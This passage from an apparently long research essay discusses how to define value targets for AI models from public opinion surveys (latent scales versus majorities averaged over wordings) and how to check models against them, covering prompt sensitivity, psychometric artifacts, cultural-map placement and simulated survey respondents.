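A general left–right attitude explains little of people's opinions on separate issues, so a model trained to match their average left–right position would learn little about what they think on each one. It could also take moderate positions that most people reject, as in Broockman's five-voter example.

Analysts also influence a latent target in ways that are easy to miss, because they choose the items, the number of dimensions and the names of the dimensions. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that rotating the axes of a two-dimensional model doesn't change the ratings it predicts, so researchers have to adopt a convention before they can call one axis "politics" and the other "trust". Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, warn that a component can predict people's choices well without corresponding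 to a stable value or a real social group. They suggest checking whether it reappears in resampled data, whether it predicts answers to new questions, and whether people recognise the label researchers have given it.

The missing zero also causes a practical problem. Nothing in the ratings makes 0.40 the point at which a note becomes helpful, and a lower cutoff would mean more published notes. A developer with a latent target would need a similar cutoff for every behaviour. For example, the public's average score on a permissiveness scale can't show whether an assistant should write a cruel joke on request. Somebody has to place the joke on the scale, and that person is then making the decision that the public's score was supposed to determine.

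The public would also find the target difficult to dispute. In its 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI argues that a clear public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people could not argue about which content the model should refuse. The same objection applies to a target defined as a position on a scale. Someone who reads that the model aims for 0.3 on the second dimension cannot tell which answers would change if the number were 0.2.

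Publishing the data and code can partly make up for this. X releases its ratings and scoring program, and Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model in about three hours on a single graphics processor. Outside experts can find a flaw in a latent method and show how much difference it makes. But most people can't do that, and a value target presented as based on public opinion should be open to objections from people who don't know what a factor model is.

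### Majorities on specific behaviours

A majority view on a specific behaviour is much easier to explain than a score on a scale. If a target includes "most people think the assistant should give both sides of a political question unless the user asks for one", anyone can disagree with it, ask who took part or commission another survey. It also applies directly to the behaviour, without placing anything on a scale.

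The weakness is that one wording can determine the answer. Political content was one of the areas where OpenAI's participants disagreed with the Spec, and it would be easy to write questions about it that give different results. A pollster could ask whether an AI assistant should refuse to write campaign messages aimed at particular groups of voters, or whether people should be allowed to use an assistant to write messages for the voters they want to reach. The first question makes people think of manipulation, and the second makes them think of freedom. A developer who asked only one of them might adopt a rule that answers to the other would have led them to reject.

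Averaging over several wordings deals with this while keeping the target specific. The table shows each kind of target applied to the invented polls on a rent cap and a sick pay law, in which 500 people answered each of four wordings.

| Target | Rent cap | Sick pay |
|---|---|---|
| Majority on wording A | Against (44% support) | In favour (58%) |
| Majority on wording D | In favour (56%) | In favour (71%) |
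| Majority averaged over four wordings | None (50%) | In favour (64%) |
| Average score on an economic scale | 0 | 0 |

The average score does not distinguish the two policies, and if only one wording is used, the majority on the rent cap depends on which wording that is. A majority averaged over wordings avoids both problems, so it is the best basis for a rule about one behaviour.

The main drawback of polling people in several wordings is the number of answers it requires. A panel of 1,000 people who each answer twenty questions provides 20,000 answers. If each behaviour needs 1,000 answers spread over four wordings, the panel can cover only twenty behaviours, compared with the 986 prompts in CoVal. A developer could first use a method that needs fewer answers, such as ranking answers or rating criteria, to find where people disagree with each other or with the current rules, and then poll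 carefully on those cases. OpenAI's study was already a search of this kind, and the next step would have been to ask people about the proposed rules in several wordings.

The developer can still use latent models to check the wordings against one another and to see whether support for a behaviour comes from one camp or several. It would publish the percentage as the target and the model as supporting evidence.

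### Keeping the whole distribution

A target that records only the majority answer leaves out the people who disagree with it. A target could instead record the whole distribution of answers, which would distinguish a split of 64% in favour and 36% against from one of 95% and 5%. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish matching the distribution from presenting the range of views that people hold and from following a particular view on request, two aims that developers often confuse with it.

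A distribution of answers is only as reliable as the question that produced it. On the rent cap, wordings A and D would give opposite distributions. A model trained to match either one would copy the wording effect along with the opinion, and the result would look more precise than a simple majority. The developer should therefore average the distribution over wordings too, and publish the range.

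Even an accurate distribution can hide who disagrees with whom. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally sized group prefer option A, so the public is split 50–50 overall. A model that attributed 20% support to the first group and 80% to the second would match the total but misrepresent both groups. Publishing a distribution for each group would expose the mistake, but the estimates become less reliable as the groups get smaller. If a thousand respondents are split evenly over four wordings and ten groups, each cell has 25 people.

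A distribution of opinions also doesn't determine how a model should behave. An assistant that refused a request 36% of the time because 36% of people think it should refuse would be unpredictable and satisfy nobody. If asked about a contested opinion, the assistant can describe the main views and how common they are, but when it has to act, somebody needs to choose a rule for turning the percentages into behaviour.

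Defaults that users can change are one way to handle disagreement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguish between what an AI system should do by default and what it should do on request, which a question with two answers can't capture. The Model Spec already has hard rules that users can't change and defaults that they can. If 64% of people support a behaviour, the developer could make it the default and let the other 36% change it. This works only when the choice mainly affects the user. It wouldn't help with targeted campaign messages, for example, because the people who receive them have no say in the setting.

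Any value target describes opinion at one date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulated people whose personal assistants pulled them towards the assistants' models of their past values. When conditions changed, a strong and unchanging pull kept the simulated people from adapting. These results follow from the rules the researchers gave the simulation, so they aren't a forecast, but the risk they illustrate is a good reason to put a date on a value target and repeat the survey.

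### The missing comparison

None of these projects built a latent target and a majority target from the same respondents and compared them. The nearest evidence is the comparison of Birdwatch's latent method with a baseline that lacked it, but that comparison was about whether notes were helpful, not how an AI system should behave. Hitzig and colleagues compared two ways of combining the same ratings, and the long and short versions of CoVal ordered pairs of answers the same way about 90% of the time. But both versions were sets of criteria for particular prompts, so the result has little bearing on whether a developer should use a scale.

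A direct comparison would ask the same large sample about perhaps twenty contested behaviours, each in several wordings, along with enough related items to fit a scale. Researchers could then derive three targets: the majorities on one wording, the majorities averaged over wordings, and a latent-variable model's predictions from people's scores. To judge between them, researchers would need a measure that none of the three had used, such as the choices a separate random sample makes after trying each version of the behaviour and reading the strongest arguments on both sides. The best target would be the one that most often matched those choices. Its advantage should appear mainly where opinion is close to evenly divided, because all three targets would probably agree on the other behaviours.

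## Checking an AI model against the target

The simplest way for a developer to check whether a model meets the target is to ask it each survey question once and compare its answers with the public's. This has the same flaw as measuring public opinion with a single question, because a model's answers also depend on the wording.

For a language model, the wording includes everything in the prompt, such as the system prompt (instructions the developer places before the user's text) and the order of the answer options. Output is also partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

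### How far a model's answers move

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models and found that all of them changed their answers after edits that don't change people's answers. *The Generation Gap* (2024) asked 249 questions from the World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries, using eight prompts for each question. The answers were inconsistent on 56.3% of the questions. Many of the changes were probably small, because on 95.5% of the questions more than half of the answers fell on one option or the options next to it.

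Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the shifts in models' answers caused by question format with the differences between countries. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions with four ordered options. They then reversed the order of the options, or asked for the option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey was 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that.

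Khan and colleagues also showed that a finding can depend on a single answer option. Earlier researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues also found that it preferred some countries when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, it chose neutral in every comparison. The neutral answer may only be a habit from training, but a check with just one of these scales would have found either clear favouritism or none, depending on the scale.

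Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten survey questions to twelve models. They used 30 system prompts, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person". They also ran one fixed prompt ten times. For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

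Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers across the ten runs, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. When the ratio is above 1, one answer isn't enough to reliably distinguish a model from the group average. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that gave usable answers (42%).

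That percentage depends on the formula. If σ_seed is 0.3, σ_prompt is 0.4 and σ_culture is 0.6, adding the two noise terms gives a ratio of 0.7/0.6 = 1.17. The usual rule for independent errors gives a total noise of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.83. The ratio also depends on the choice of models, because one extreme model widens σ_culture and makes the others look steadier. The measurements also missed some of the random variation in the commercial models, which lowers their ratios.

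A model's size and price did not reliably predict how steady its answers were. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a median ratio of 1.14, while its smaller GPT-4o-mini had 0.00 on the same prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of the 29 alternative prompts. Its answers had a standard deviation of only 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so most of these changes were probably a point or two.

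Some recent results are more reassuring. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes in AI models, reversed the order of its answer options and found that the average score moved by about 0.03. The models' scores in the two orders correlated at .93 when they chose from fixed options and .73 when they answered freely. These scores are averages over a whole set of items, so they should be steadier than single answers, for the same reason that scales are. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) found only small differences between four versions of an instruction to answer consistently, in a task where models predicted a person's answers from that person's earlier ones.

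### Whether models have the dimensions that people have

Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, but interpreting a score on a dimension also requires assuming that the items measure the same thing in a model as in people. *Position* (2025), which calls for tests designed for AI, describes this equivalence as a necessary condition for comparing models with people. Researchers can test for it as they would with two groups of people.

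Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared them with 20,993 people. The questionnaire mixes statements such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". Their model of an answer is

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

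Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's trait and ε_ij is noise. The sign k_j is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones, and b_i is the respondent's tendency to choose high or low numbers regardless of the item's content.

Suppose a model averages 4.2 out of 5 on the ordinary items for anxiety and 3.8 on the reversed ones. Adding half the difference to the midpoint of 3 gives an estimated trait score of 3.2. Subtracting 3 from the average of the two figures gives an estimated response bias of 1.0. A questionnaire with only ordinary items would give this model an anxiety score of 4.2, and one with only reversed items would give it 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, so the choice of items could make it look anxious or calm.

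A trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions across respondents, while response bias pushes them in the same direction. On the anxiety items, the two averages correlated at −.82 among people and +.68 among models. If averaging has removed nearly all the noise, response bias accounts for (1 + correlation)/2 of the variation, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five personality traits, Meyer and colleagues put this share at 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

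Part of the contrast could arise because the models have similar traits, so trait differences explain little of the variation in their answers. But the trait estimates also clustered near the midpoint of every scale, as they would if the models' answers hardly depended on the items' content. The ten commercial models had less response bias than the open ones, though still more than people.

High reliability is weak evidence about a model if all the items are worded in the same direction. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three models agreed with opposite statements, shifting their answers by up to 1.5 scale points. The human factor model fitted their answers badly even where Cronbach's alpha looked acceptable.

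Models may have shared dimensions of their own. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from personality to values. A single component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models. Ignoring signs, it had a correlation of .946 with scores on an empathy questionnaire and .913 with scores on a questionnaire about the need for definite answers. The two questionnaires' scores must therefore have a correlation of at least .73 with each other, so much of the apparent difference between models in empathy is also a difference in their need for definite answers.

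Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the component partly as willingness to claim inner experiences, such as bodily feelings, and partly as a tendency to avoid socially desirable answers. The items' properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly they related to the component.

### Placing models on the cultural map

The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map is the best-known set of human value dimensions used to describe AI models. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, such as security and conformity, to self-expression. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators behind the map: happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, post-materialism and autonomy.

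The map has a good record as a summary of countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) notes that independent researchers have recovered similar dimensions at different times. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports correlations of about .83 to .90 between self-expression values and indices of democracy.

In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise with a map of 88 countries, and all ten models they could place were in the self-expression half. Their average position was only 0.39 map units from the earlier average. Individual models' positions were much less certain. Changing the tone of the system prompt moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than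 0.11.

Refusals made it impossible to place two models. Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, refused the question on national pride. Safety training makes refusals most likely on the questions that distinguish countries best, so a developer can't treat the missing answers as random.

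*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) asked models to answer for particular countries in particular survey years and scored their answers with the same equally weighted formula used for human answers. The models reproduced differences between countries better than changes over time.

A position on the map leaves out most of the detail in the ten answers. A model that is one standard deviation more secular than average on God and one standard deviation more traditional on abortion gets the same position as a model that is average on both, if the two questions have equal weight and the other answers match. The ten questions also leave out most of what a value target covers, such as whether an assistant should refuse a request, protect a secret or give both sides of an argument. A model could therefore share Sweden's position and still behave in ways that most Swedes reject.

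Comparing answers question by question keeps more of the detail. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) had models give a percentage for each answer option on 144 questions, and scored how closely these matched the real percentages in 66 countries. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek-R1 scored .897 for the United States and .786 for Egypt. High scores can mislead, because the model scored .895 for Chile but the average of all countries' answers was even closer to Chile's.

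### Whether closeness on some values predicts closeness on others

A developer might assume that a model that resembles a population on a few dimensions also resembles it on the rest. Khan and colleagues tested a version of this assumption with social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism and attitudes to unequal power. They divided 65 countries among five models, and each model answered a 24-question survey on behalf of its countries. They grouped the countries by similarity on all six dimensions and repeated the grouping with every smaller set of dimensions.

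Groupings based on only a few of the six dimensions agreed with the grouping based on all six about as poorly as random groupings would. With more dimensions, agreement rose above .8, where 1 means identical. The surveys of real people showed much the same pattern, so the difficulty lies partly in the dimensions and not only in the models.

Part of the rise was guaranteed, because a set of five dimensions contains most of the information in the full six. The test also compared countries with one another rather than a model with a population. A more direct test would measure the gap between a model and a country on a random half of the questions, then check whether that gap predicts the gap on the other half across many models and countries.

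### Simulated respondents

A developer might also use a model to stand in for the public by telling it to answer as a series of invented people, which is much cheaper than a survey. The simulated answers have to match the real distribution of answers to each item and, if the developer wants to fit a scale to them, the real correlations between items.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o-mini against a survey of about 60,000 Americans, using 84 policy questions and 20 demographic groups. The model either answered each question twenty times as a member of a group or estimated the group's percentages directly. The direct estimates were closer to the real answers in 77% of cases, and the simulated individuals agreed with one another far too often. But a model that estimates public opinion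 accurately doesn't necessarily follow it.

Matching the correlations is harder. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared the factor loadings of simulated and real respondents, using a measure that equals 1 when the two patterns match. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, the average was .859, but chance alone produced .764, and only 27 of 37 models clearly beat chance. On a questionnaire about work performance, the average was .828 against .365 for chance, and every model with a usable solution clearly beat chance.

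Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that simulated Americans answer far too consistently across issues. They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents in three surveys. The simulated answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, correlated 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly as the real ones. Adjusting the simulated answers to match the real distribution of answers on every item left the correlations too strong.

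An error of that size would seriously mislead anyone building a scale. A ten-item scale has a reliability of .53 if the real correlation between items is .10, but it would appear to have a reliability of .81 if the simulated correlation were .30.

Making the model answer more randomly weakens the correlations, but it also makes the simulated people unreliable. On Qwen, an open model, the usual remedies gave test–retest reliabilities of 33% to 59% of the human level. Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person lasting differences from others in the same party:

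1. Draw a level of political engagement for each person (high for 25%, middling for 35%, low for 40%), the importance of six broad values, and a deviation from their party's usual view on each subject. Highly engaged people get no deviations, and the least engaged get the most.
2. Describe these in the prompt and read the model's probability for each answer option.
3. Raise each probability to the power 1/0.15 and rescale. A 60–40 split between two answers becomes about 94–6, which raises the chance of giving the same answer twice from 52% to 88%.
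4. Shift the answers so that the totals within each party match those of a real survey.

The table shows Qwen's results on a 14-item survey that real respondents answered twice, ten days apart. The totals within each party match the real ones in every simulated version.

| Source of answers | Error in correlations | Reliability relative to people | Correlations between unrelated issues relative to people |
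|---|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Demographic profile only | 1.65 | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Demographic profile, with a stronger version of step 3 (power 1/0.05) | 2.54 | 0.94 | 1.66 |
| Drawn predispositions | 1.68 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

The profile alone matches the correlations about as well as the new method, but only because its answers are so noisy. When Bang and colleagues compared methods at 90% of human reliability, their method had the lowest error in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. On GPT-6.1-Sol, a closed model that doesn't expose the probabilities needed for step 3, their method did worse than the best alternative after matching the totals within each party.

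The method also assumes that people who rarely follow politics have unusual but stable opinions, as Achen's account implies and Converse's does not. Bang and colleagues support this assumption by noting that reliability didn't fall among weaker partisans in their data, but Freeder and colleagues found that stability did fall among people who couldn't place the parties. A scale fitted to these simulated people would partly reflect the assumptions used to create them. The method also needs the totals from a real survey, so it can't replace one.

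Simulated respondents are also a poor way to measure the size of wording effects. News-style frames moved real people's answers by 0.10 standard deviations on average. They moved the answers Qwen simulated by 0.64 with demographic profiles and by 0.39 to 0.48 with drawn predispositions. The pattern of effects was similar to the human one, so a simulation might help a pollster decide which wordings to test on people.

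A more modest use of language models is to fill gaps in a real survey. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, deleted half the answers to each of 140 opinion questions, had models fill them in, and checked whether this preserved the link between each opinion and political ideology. When the deletions were random, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 91% of the time with the best model and 96% with a standard statistical method. The models also used hundreds of times more computing than the statistical method. Set-ups that predicted individual answers more accurately did not reliably preserve the link better.

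### A checking procedure

If the target is a rule about behaviour, the check should test behaviour. To find out whether an assistant gives both sides of political questions, a developer should ask it political questions and count how often it gives both sides. Asking whether it agrees with the rule measures how it describes itself. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar approach to place models on the cultural map, based on their choices in invented situations.

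Each item needs several prompts, which should include the exact wordings from the survey behind the target so that the model and the public answer the same questions. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because one model had refused the original question. This item was the noisiest of their ten, with a median ratio of 1.45, which fell to 0.95 when they returned to "How important is God". The other prompts should vary the vocabulary, reverse the direction of half the statements, change the order of the options and include versions with and without a neutral answer. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to models, automates many of these changes.

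Developers should set the prompts and the pass mark before seeing any answers, because the choice of prompts can determine whether the model passes. They should count refusals separately, because scoring a refusal as a middle answer would make an evasive model look moderate and consistent.

The next step is to calculate the reliability of the answers. With a single model, items take the place of people in the usual formula, so reliability is the share of the variance between items that comes from real differences in how the model treats them. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, these differences have a variance of 0.04, the choice of prompt adds 0.03 and random sampling adds 0.02.

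| Design | Answers per item | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, run once | 1 | .44 |
| One prompt, run eight times | 8 | .55 |
| Eight prompts, run once each | 8 | .86 |
| Eight prompts, run five times each | 40 | .90 |

Repeating one prompt helps little because every run contains the same wording error. Even with a reliability of .86, the margin of error on each item is about 15 points either way, so a developer checking whether a model is within ten points of the target would need about 20 differently worded prompts for each item.

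The report should show the result for each item beside any dimension score. A model that supports one behaviour 20 points more than the public and another 20 points less has an average gap of 0, even though it misses the target on both.

Some items should stay out of training. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how groups in China and the United States would answer World Values Survey questions, then tested them on 31 Chinese and 42 American questions left out of training. The largest improvement over an untrained model was 34% on the new questions and 31% on the familiar ones. The new questions came from the same survey, so they were an easier test than situations unlike anything in the training data.

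A developer should leave some whole behaviours out of training, as well as some wordings of the trained ones, and test the model on both. Suppose a model is 5 points from the target on the trained items, 6 points away on new wordings of them, and 25 points away on the behaviours left out. The training has carried over to new wordings, but it has not given the model a general attitude that covers new behaviours.

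The same check should cover groups that the training did not aim at. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, trained a Polish model on the five demographic groups whose survey answers it had matched worst. Its error fell by 16.8%, but the groups it matched worst changed from older Americans to older Chinese people.
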